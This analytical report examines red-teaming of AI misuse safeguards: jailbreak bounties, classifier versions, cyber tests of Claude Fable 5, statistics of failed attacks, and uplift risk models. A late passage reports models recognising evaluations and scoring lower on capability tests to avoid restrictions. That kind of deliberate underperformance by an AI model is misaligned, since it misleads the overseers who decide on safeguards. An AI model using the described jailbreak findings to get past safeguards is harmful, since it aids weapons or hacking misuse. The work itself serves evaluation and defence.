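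An attacker who used the second jailbreak would get advice from a badly impaired model. The difference between the two jailbreaks worried the researchers more than the average loss did, because it suggests that attackers could find others that preserve more of the model's ability. An exam is also an imperfect substitute for a long technical project, in which a person can ask again when an answer looks wrong.

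Anthropic's 2025 trial tested whether a model's answers helped novices plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Participants, in three groups of eight, had up to 16 hours to write a plan, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the safeguarded model and a tool that applied a known jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet.

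The significant difference between the two groups with a model is good evidence that this jailbreak made the model much less useful. The similarity between the jailbreak group and the internet group is much weaker evidence because the groups were so small. Technical problems also led Anthropic to give the jailbreak group three days while the others had two, and it is hard to say whether the extra day made up for these problems. Anthropic warned against assuming that the result applies to every jailbreak.

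### Tests before the first protected release

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was Anthropic's first model deployed under its third level of safeguards, which include these classifiers. Anthropic applied these safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model required them. Before the release, it ran two kinds of automated test on the release candidate. Coverage tests check whether the classifiers detect undisguised dangerous material, and robustness tests check whether they still detect it during an attack. In both, blocking either the prompt or the answer counted as a success.

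| Kind of test | Material | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | WMDP, a public set of proxy questions | 64.6% |
| Coverage | Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images | 72.3% |
| Coverage | Anthropic's own trial of attack planning | 100% |
| Robustness | Known jailbreak techniques applied to 25 biology questions | 99.7% |
| Robustness | Recorded attacks that had worked on a model without enough protection | 98.3% |

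Like WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out some clearly hazardous material, so Anthropic did not expect to block every question on either test. The scores are consistent with a classifier that targets a narrow set of dangers, but they also confirm that a user could still get help with much of the related biology.

Even with a failure rate of only 0.3%, roughly 30 of about 10,000 attacks got through. On the recorded attacks, the release candidate let through about a quarter as many as the earlier, heavily tested system.

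Before the launch, Anthropic also ran a bounty through HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs, in which people attacked the new classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This and other red-teaming found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. Most of the extracted information was much worse than what the model gave without safeguards, though this varied. Without the number of jailbreaks or the hours spent looking for them, a reader can't tell whether this bounty went better or worse than the public contest.

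### Four versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues give much better numbers for four later systems. The "last-generation" system had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The second used one classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation. The third put a classifier that needs little compute in front of a more accurate one. The fourth, intended for real products, replaced the first of those two classifiers with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity.

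Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it got the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail that the unsafeguarded model gave.

| Version | Model it guarded | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
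|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the bounty | 0.036% |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers estimated that the four complete successes against the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each. The one complete success against the second version took 100 hours. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. The production version needed 3.5% as much computing as the last-generation system.

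The rates fall steadily down the table, but they depend on very few events. If the production version had been as easy to break as the last-generation one, 198,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but there would have been a roughly 12% chance of seeing one or none. Chance could easily explain the difference between the production and two-stage versions. The true uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest because one talented person can find several jailbreaks, so the queries are not independent. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty payments before testing the third version. The data suggest that the newer systems are more robust, but they don't establish that the production version is almost four times as robust as the last-generation one.

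The main result for the production version is that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the paper defines a universal jailbreak as a method that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The single high-risk jailbreak got answers to six or seven of the eight questions at half detail, which seems to meet that definition. The negative result therefore refers to a stricter standard, in which one jailbreak has to get answers to all eight.

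The bounty's 569,000 queries against the two-stage version produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants' many attempts were therefore a poor substitute for a smaller number by the best attackers. The figures for the production version come from the same bounty method, so experts with similar tools might have done better against that version too.

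### Claude Fable 5

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic needed safeguards for a model with much stronger hacking abilities. Its cyber safeguards follow the design of the production classifiers, in which a probe screens all traffic and a second model examines what the probe flags. Anthropic expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect.

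The testers worked on tasks such as exploiting a software flaw or creating ransomware, and some tasks took many steps. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. For several exercises, it replaced Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
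|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later some multi-step tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
| Public bounty run with Gray Swan, an AI security firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
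| Private bounty run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five on another technique | Exploited one flaw in the Firefox browser and completed some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one task | No successes |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
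| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of short tasks completed |

The unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, with or without a public jailbreak. The British institute's red-teamers took a few hours at most to develop a jailbreak that worked on single requests. The results probably differ because the partner used attacks that anyone could find online, while the institute developed its own. Zero compliance under public jailbreaks is still valuable evidence, since most would-be attackers would start with them, but it doesn't show how long a specialist would need to develop a new one.

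The institute also described its results as interim. It kept testing after the release and was working on changes that might make the attack succeed on long tasks. It warned that the hours it took do not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short time.

The bounties were weaker tests than their totals suggest. Participants could not reach the model through an API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. In the public competition, they attacked Opus 4.8, whose probe was trained for that model and was not identical to Fable 5's. Participants in the private competition attacked Fable 5, but Anthropic says identity checks and a short schedule kept the number of attempts low. They found the work so discouraging that Anthropic continued the competition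 as paid hourly work to keep people involved.

Anthropic's automated attacker had more freedom than the bounty participants because it could backtrack when blocked and split a task into parts. It completed 73% of the short tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each behind its normal safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. The difference is large, and the comparison is fairly well controlled because the attacker and the tasks were the same. But Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on attacks from internal automated red-teamers. If these resembled the attacker in the test, the classifiers had an advantage they would lack against an unfamiliar attacker.

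Anthropic also measured its safeguards' coverage with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns. A user might therefore see a good deal of preliminary work before a block, and the number of blocked runs does not measure how useful that work was.

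When Fable 5's safeguards block a request in Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over. The safeguards therefore mainly restrict access to the ability Fable 5 has beyond Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to that older model. This is a narrower claim than saying Fable 5 gives no help with hacking, since the automated attacker could get Opus 4.8 to complete more than half of its tasks.

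The system card's section on robustness testing covers only the cyber safeguards, although Anthropic also added new biology and chemistry classifiers for the release. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to allow more harmless requests and checked that it still generally caught harmful ones.

Public summaries of the testing were more reassuring than the details. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the US government, the British institute and other organizations had spent thousands of hours on red-teaming before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic defines a universal cyber jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, so the statement is consistent with the system card. But the statement omits the jailbreak that the institute found within hours. The card gives hours for only some of the exercises, and these total not much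 more than 1,000. Anthropic also said after the launch that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers can't compare that judgment with any of the others without knowing the hours, tasks and results behind it.

### What can be compared

The most reliable comparisons come from exercises that changed only one thing. Replaying the same prompts through different safeguards showed that classifiers stopped far more of them than refusal training did. Running the same automated attacker against three models showed that Fable 5's safeguards were much harder for that attacker to beat than those of the other two.

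Comparing hours between exercises is much more likely to mislead. The 27-hour average for the last-generation classifiers comes from red-teamers' own reports, while Anthropic described the 33-hour minimum in the public contest as an estimate. Contest participants also got repeated feedback from a grader, while most participants in the invited bounty had only one chance to resubmit. The 183 active participants in that first bounty averaged about 26 hours each, less than any winner of the public contest needed, so many may have stopped before they had a realistic chance of success.

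Rates per attempt can be just as misleading. The public cyber bounty for Fable 5's safeguards produced two successes in about 100,000 attempts, or 0.02 per thousand. That almost exactly matches the rate for the last-generation weapons classifiers, but only by coincidence. A success in the cyber bounty meant completing a single task, while a success in the weapons bounty meant finding one method that got at least six of eight questions answered.

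Any comparison must also include how much harmless traffic the safeguards refuse. The 2024 prototype withstood about 4,700 hours of attack while refusing 44% of ordinary traffic, and the production version withstood about 1,700 hours while refusing 0.05%. The production result involves less testing, but it is much better evidence that a company can protect a product people would want to use. An hour of red-teaming in 2026 may also be a harder test than an hour in 2024, because attackers learn. In 2025 Anthropic pointed out that few models had such classifiers yet, and that jailbreakers would probably develop techniques for them.

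The wording of negative results has also changed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. That finding relies on a severity rating, while earlier reports counted answered questions, so readers can't tell from it whether the newer model is harder to break. They also can't use these exercises to rank Anthropic against its competitors, because all of them tested Claude models, mostly with questions and pass marks that Anthropic chose.

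## What a failed attack proves

When a red team fails, the developer learns that its members did not get past the safeguards they tested in the time they had. The decision to release the model depends on a claim about untested people who will attack later. Red-teamers are never quite a fair sample of those attackers. Assuming that they are makes it simple to calculate how much their failures prove, but the result is only a starting point.

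### The rule of three

Suppose that each of n red-teamers works independently and has the same probability p of breaking the safeguards. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p, with 95% confidence, if it would produce an unbroken run of failures less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the one for which

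(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who wrote about it in 1983 for medical studies in which nothing had gone wrong.

If 300 red-teamers all fail, the true success rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1%. After 30 failures, the upper limit is about 10%. A single failure rules out almost nothing, because the upper limit is still 95%.

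The arithmetic is easy to misuse because the result depends on what counts as one trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, changing each in response to the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial begins only when somebody else starts without knowing what the first person learned. By this standard, the 20 hours that 10a Labs spent failing at one hacking task count as one trial. The 2,000 failed submissions in the private bounty for Claude Fable 5 would give a limit of 0.15% if they were independent, but about 7% if 40 people made them.

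None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty found a universal jailbreak by the strict definition, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 1.6%. In the public contest a few months later, 4 of the 339 people who passed the first question went on to pass all eight, a rate of 1.2%. At that rate, 183 people would all fail about 11% of the time. The two exercises used different classifiers and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but the 2024 result could not rule out a success rate like the one in 2025.

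### One success among many attackers

A low success rate for each attacker can still mean a high chance that somebody succeeds. Suppose 100 people, each as able and persistent as the 339 in the contest, independently attack the same system. The probability that they all fail is (1 − 4/339)¹⁰⁰, or about 31%, so there is about a 69% chance that at least one succeeds.

Four successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 3%, so the chance that at least one of 100 attackers succeeds could be anywhere from a little over a quarter to about 95%. If only the one jailbreak that Anthropic judged clearly universal counts as a success, the estimate of that chance falls to 26%.

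The table combines this calculation with the rule of three. The second column shows how many independent attempts must all fail before a developer can treat the rate in the first column as an upper limit.

| Success rate per attacker | Failures needed | Chance that at least one of 10 succeeds | Of 100 | Of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
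| 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To bring the chance that at least one of 100 attackers succeeds down to 10%, a developer would need 3,000 red-teamers to try and fail. If each worked for 50 hours, the average for the contest's winners, this would take 150,000 hours, more than 30 times the estimated total for the 2024 bounty. Counting failures alone can't show that a large group of capable attackers will fail.

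### Why the figures do not transfer

Attackers do not all have the same chance of success. Suppose one person in 100 can nearly always break the safeguards and the other 99 never can. The average success rate is about 1%, but the result of a test depends on whether the developer recruited one of the experts. The 339 people in the contest had already beaten the classifiers once, so they were probably more skilled than most people who would want a weapon. But someone committed to an attack might keep trying for months, while a contestant with only a prize to lose might give up after a weekend.

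Attackers also copy each other. If all 100 use the same method, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that anyone gets through falls from 69% to about 1.2%. The expected number of successes doesn't change, because if the method works, it works for all 100.

When red-teamers copy each other, their failures are weaker evidence. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey research. If a sample consists of groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, it is worth about as much as an independent sample half its size. As a rough guide, 300 failures would then count as about 158, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to 1.9%.

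Publishing jailbreaks makes an even bigger difference. Clymer and colleagues point out that a release lets a much larger group of people look for jailbreaks, and that those who find and share one need not intend any harm. The number of attackers in the calculation should therefore include everyone who might post a working method. If 1,000 hobbyists each have an independent 0.1% chance of finding a jailbreak, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will, and a novice who reads the post needs hardly any skill. How much this matters depends on how soon the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

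### Getting more from each failure

The rule of three gives a beginner's failure the same weight as an expert's. Kaur proposes weighing a failure by how well the attack distinguishes weak safeguards from strong ones. Suppose an expert team would break weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against strong safeguards as against weak ones. If it fails, someone who had thought weak and strong safeguards equally likely should now put the chance of weak safeguards at 10%.

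Now suppose another team would break weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 85% of the time. Five failures in a row by this team are slightly weaker evidence of strong safeguards than one failure by the expert team.

Weighing failures this way is a better guide to running a test than counting attempts, but Kaur's percentages are illustrative, not measured. A developer can measure how often a team breaks deliberately weakened safeguards, but it is hard to know that any safeguards are strong. The method also compares only two possibilities, so strong evidence that safeguards are not weak doesn't show that the success rate is as low as 0.1%.

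Failed prompts can also help estimate the risk that an attack will succeed later. A language model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a prompt that fails once may still have a small chance of working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this chance for each prompt in a small test set. They fitted a curve to the ten highest chances and extended it to predict how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set was to work. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

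A developer could use such forecasts to find a problem before any test prompt succeeds. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, and across all of Jones and colleagues' tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. They also assumed attackers who don't adapt, and drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar forecast that used 30% of 7,725 prompts to predict risk in the rest. Those prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so the rest may have resembled the prompts used for the forecast more than a new attacker's would.

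A reported success rate can also depend on how many tries an attack gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that allowed one attack method 392 tries per question and another only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A developer that reports a low success rate should therefore say how many tries each success or failure represents.

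### What has to be true of the test

Even a perfect calculation describes only the test. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues state each assumption that connects a test to real attacks as a separate claim, so each needs its own evidence.

The tested safeguards must match the released ones or be easier to break. In 2025, Anthropic did not fully meet this condition because part of its evidence came from attacks on earlier classifiers.

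Graders must also recognize successful attacks. If they miss half of them, 300 apparent failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2%, rather than 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues show that high overall accuracy is not enough to prevent this kind of error. In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and an automated grader is 80% accurate on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

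The questions must represent what an attacker would need to ask. Davies, who leads the AI Security Institute's red team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A failed attack on the biological requests would therefore not have shown that the model could resist attacks on the other subjects. Badly chosen questions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten published requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity and found that only one clearly did.

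Kaur shows mathematically that a test can have a near-perfect record while the product fails most of the time, if harmful answers come from requests that are almost absent from the test but common in use. Drawing conclusions about the product from the test therefore requires an assumption about how the test requests relate to those in use. Kaur found that the prompts in two public sets of harmful requests resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' questions. This doesn't show that the sets are unlike real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

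Testers must be at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues ask for red-teamers who are more competent "on average" than individual novices. This supports a claim about a typical novice, but when there are many attackers, the most capable one matters most. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's approach is to give the red team extra advantages, because a bad actor might put in much more effort than the team. These advantages can make up for the team's shorter hours, but probably not for its failure to think of a method.

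The calculations also assume that attackers' methods do not improve, which is the least realistic of the conditions. A test measures the success rate only for the techniques and tools available at the time. If new techniques make attacks four times as likely to work, an upper limit of 1% becomes 4%, and the developer can't learn this from the old test. Defenses improve too. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. A developer can't count on that trend continuing, so it should treat a red-team result as applying to the time of the test.

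Finally, the model must behave in tests as it does in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If a model changes its behavior in the same way whenever it recognizes a test, asking it more questions adds little evidence, because the change affects every answer.

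Clymer and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to spoil a test of misuse safeguards by faking good behavior. They argued that it would need a hidden goal compatible with helping novices cause mass harm, and that models couldn't fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. The argument about goals is still persuasive, but the argument about ability is much weaker now that models often recognize tests. The danger is greater when a developer argues that its model lacks dangerous abilities, because a model that deliberately underperforms on ability tests would look safe enough to release without stronger safeguards.

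### Help that looks harmless

A dangerous project also requires much ordinary technical knowledge. An attacker might get useful help without triggering a safeguard by asking only questions that a student or an engineer could ask. A red team that tries only to get answers to openly dangerous questions will miss this help, so its failures do not establish an upper limit on how much help the model can give.

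Anthropic designed its classifiers to catch such questions, but only test results can show that they do. Any classifier is also limited in what it can block. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI systems are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Biologists have good reasons to want this help, and a classifier that blocked all of it would make the model nearly useless to them.

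The tests therefore leave out some questions, and spending more hours on the same ones won't fix that. A better test would give one group the safeguarded model, without any jailbreak, and compare their finished plans with those of a group that had only the internet. Graders would then count all the help the model gave, including answers to questions that looked innocent.

### Finding flaws and proving their absence

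A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but no number of failed attacks proves that it has none. Programmers have long made the same objection about software testing. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, which is good reason to expect them in the next one.

More advanced statistics do not remove this asymmetry. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that steers a model toward harmful answers to prove a lower limit on their probability. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower limit of zero because harmful answers are rare. Raising that limit provides useful evidence of danger, but a developer that wants to show safety needs a low upper limit.

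Developers can reply that they don't claim their safeguards are unbreakable. Anthropic's criterion used the words "highly unlikely", and in 2025 the company said explicitly that it did not interpret its standard as requiring safeguards to be 100% effective. Failed attacks can support a weaker claim, such as that a skilled person would probably need many hours to find a universal jailbreak. If several capable people each try for 30 hours and fail, most people with similar skills would probably need more than 30 hours.

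Kaur gives another reason not to dismiss failed attacks. If the question is whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one harmful answer would be. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, however, one harmful answer is about 26 times as strong as a clean result. Failed attacks are therefore good evidence against frequent failures but very weak evidence against rare ones, which is a serious limitation where a single rare failure could contribute to a catastrophe.

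Some testers now report what a jailbreak costs. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, attacked four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. A cost estimate is more useful than a statement that nobody succeeded, because readers can compare it with what an attacker could spend. But the estimate depends on the attacks FAR.AI tried, and someone with a better method might pay much less.

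The reply answers the objection, but the developer now has to prove that attackers would be unable or unwilling to overcome the obstacles they face. Otherwise, those obstacles don't make an attack unlikely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but acknowledges that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

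The reply is fairly convincing for a novice working alone. The people who beat Anthropic's classifiers were skilled and needed dozens of hours, so a beginner would probably give up or get poor answers. Money is less of an obstacle, since the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example may have up to $30,000, about twice FAR.AI's figure, but that novice would still have to find a seller, recognize a genuine jailbreak and avoid detection. The reply is much weaker for novices as a group, because they need only one skilled person to publish a method. Anthropic estimates that such jailbreaks would be public on at most one day in five, but even then a novice could sometimes find one ready-made.

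The reply mostly fails for a well-resourced group. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the AI Security Institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. A group with millions of dollars could pay $14,000 many times and hire several specialists to work separately. If ten specialists each had a 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded.

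Such a group would still face obstacles. Few people are as good at this work as the institute's staff, and recruiting them for a crime is risky. The institute also couldn't reliably complete long hacking tasks with Fable 5 in the time it had. But experts are better than novices at noticing and correcting errors in a degraded answer, so a partial success is more useful to them. The published results support the claim that an attack would take such a group days of specialist work, which is a much weaker claim than that the attack is highly unlikely to succeed. A developer worried about these attackers needs either much stronger safeguards or good evidence that the model would not help them enough to matter.

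## Turning attackers' effort into an estimate of risk

A red team can find out how long a jailbreak takes, but a developer also needs to know how many more attacks would succeed if it released the model. That depends on how many people try, how long they keep going and how much the answers help them. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an *uplift model*, a short set of equations that converts red-teamers' hours into expected harm per year. The equations are for less obvious cases, since experts can already see that the safeguards work if jailbreaking plainly takes more time than the answers would save.

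### The equations

The risk in any given situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where

- R is the expected harm per year, for example in deaths or dollars
- a is the expected number of attempts per year
- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt
- t is the time an attacker spends on an attempt
- p(t) is the probability that an attempt of length t succeeds
- f(t) is the distribution of attempt lengths, which describes how long attackers are willing to work

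The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts, short and long. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that number by D gives the expected harm.

Clymer and colleagues hold a, D and f(t) constant and let only the success curve p(t) vary. They write p_none(t) for a world in which the developer releases nothing, p_pre(t) for one with the unsafeguarded model, and p_post(t) for one with the safeguarded model. The uplift from releasing the safeguarded model is then

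U = R(post) − R(none)

The paper's equation for R(none) contains p_pre, but by the paper's definitions it should contain p_none. This looks like a misprint. Taken literally, the equation would make the world without the model as dangerous as the world with the model released without safeguards, so releasing it with any safeguard would appear to reduce risk.

One more equation brings in the red team's results:

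p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of dangerous requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number they make per day when nothing blocks them, and E(r) is the total time they spend getting past safeguards to obtain r answers. Without safeguards, an attacker who makes three requests a day needs 14 days to make 42. If jailbreaking for 42 answers takes another ten days, as estimated from the red team's effort curves, the attacker needs 24 days to reach the same chance of success. Safeguards therefore stretch the success curve to the right, and they reduce risk to the extent that attackers give up with fewer answers than they would have obtained without safeguards. Because E(r) differs between attackers, a developer has to average over the values its red team produced.

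### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack. Seventy of the attempts last four weeks, 25 last 12 weeks and five last 40 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.00001 to the chance of success without the AI model and 0.0001 with the unsafeguarded model. D is set to 1, so the results count successes, not deaths or dollars. The developer will accept an uplift below 0.03 successes a year, or about one extra success every 33 years.

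Without the AI model, the four-week attempts contribute 70 × 4 × 0.00001 = 0.0028 expected successes a year. The table shows the same calculation for each group of attackers in five situations.

| Situation | 4-week attempts | 12-week attempts | 40-week attempts | Expected successes per year | Uplift | Below 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.0028 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0.0078 | – | – |
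| Unsafeguarded model | 0.0280 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 | 0.0780 | 0.0702 | No |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 0.0140 | 0.0150 | 0.0100 | 0.0390 | 0.0312 | No |
| Safeguards impose one six-week search | 0.0028 | 0.0150 | 0.0170 | 0.0348 | 0.0270 | Yes |
| Someone shares the jailbreak from that search | 0.0280 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 | 0.0780 | 0.0702 | No |

Doubling the time corresponds to an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every request, so each day of useful help requires another day of jailbreaking. The six-week search corresponds to an attacker who finds one universal jailbreak and then uses the model freely. Attackers with 12 weeks have six left after the search, and those with 40 have 34 left. Attackers with only four weeks skip the search and work without the model. If they searched anyway, they would spend all their time on it and achieve nothing, and the uplift would be 0.0242.

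The developer's decision depends on the kind of barrier. A barrier that doubles the attacker's time narrowly fails the test. One that requires a six-week search for a jailbreak passes, but only until somebody posts the jailbreak and the uplift returns to its original level. Shortening the search to five weeks would add 0.003 to the uplift and put it exactly at the limit, and few red-team exercises could distinguish five weeks from six.

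More than half of the uplift that remains after the six-week search (0.0150 of 0.0270) comes from the five people a year who work for 40 weeks. A safeguard that takes a fixed amount of time to get around stops casual attackers but barely slows obsessive ones. The developer therefore needs to know how many obsessive attackers there are, which red-teaming cannot measure.

### Where the numbers come from

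Red-teaming supplies only E(r). Specialists in the threat have to estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none(t), and tests of the unsafeguarded model inform their estimates of p_pre(t) and Q.

Errors in these other inputs can easily change the risk estimate more than the red team's findings do. If only ten people a year attempt the attack, the unsafeguarded model's uplift is 0.007, and the developer needs no safeguards to stay below its limit. If 1,000 people attempt it, the uplift after a six-week search is 0.27, nine times the limit. For a kind of attack that hardly anyone has tried, an estimate of the number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

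The share of the uplift that safeguards remove doesn't depend on a or D. In the example, the six-week search removes 62% of the unsafeguarded model's uplift and doubling the time removes 56%, whether there are ten attackers or 1,000. A developer can defend a percentage like this with less guesswork and use it to compare safeguards, but can't use it to show that the remaining harm is acceptable, because the unsafeguarded model's total uplift is unknown.

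Human trials can help estimate the success curves. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, in which people without specialist training planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with only internet search, and others had an AI model from the start. Another group planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it on the next. This design separates the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan then estimated, as a percentage, how likely it was to lead to the weapon's release and to mass casualties.

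The trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's for other weapons too. This is a reason not to infer p_pre(t) from the quality of a model's explanations. But the experts' percentages are judgments about plans that nobody will carry out. In the worked example, a four-week attempt has a 0.004% chance of success without the model and a 0.04% chance with it. People who rate plans on a scale from 0 to 100% probably can't distinguish these chances, even though the difference accounts for much of the risk. A two-day exercise is also weak evidence of what somebody could do in 40 weeks.

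### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six simplifying assumptions behind the equations. They admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

They assume a fixed number of attempts each year, evenly spread. But a model that makes an attack look feasible may persuade more people to try. In the six-week case, the uplift exceeds the limit if the release raises the number of attempts from 100 to 109, even though the safeguards are as strong as before. A developer can allow for this by using a higher value of a in R(post) than in R(none), but then has to estimate how many people the model would encourage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates separately how much AI raises the volume of attacks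 and how much it raises their efficacy.

The least realistic assumption is probably that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. A model might make a successful attack more damaging, which would raise D. It might also lead people to continue when they would otherwise have given up. If ten of the 70 four-week attackers continued for 12 weeks as a result, the uplift after a six-week search would be 0.0326, again above the limit.

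Other barriers make the equations too pessimistic. An attacker may lack materials, equipment or manual skill, and saving time on research doesn't provide any of these. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that existing tests may miss important physical bottlenecks. If experts base p_pre(t) on such tests, they may set it too high.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) represents these barriers directly by dividing an attack into stages and multiplying the chances of completing each one, given success in the earlier stages. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of planning an attack correctly and, with a correct plan, a 1% chance of carrying out the physical work. The overall chance of success is 0.2%. An AI model that guaranteed a correct plan would raise it fivefold, but only to 1%, because the physical work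 would still fail 99% of the time.

Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely too heavily on such bottlenecks. First, an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. Three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, give about a 14% chance that at least one works. Second, laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are weakening barriers that used to depend on practical skill, so estimates for the physical stages need regular revision.

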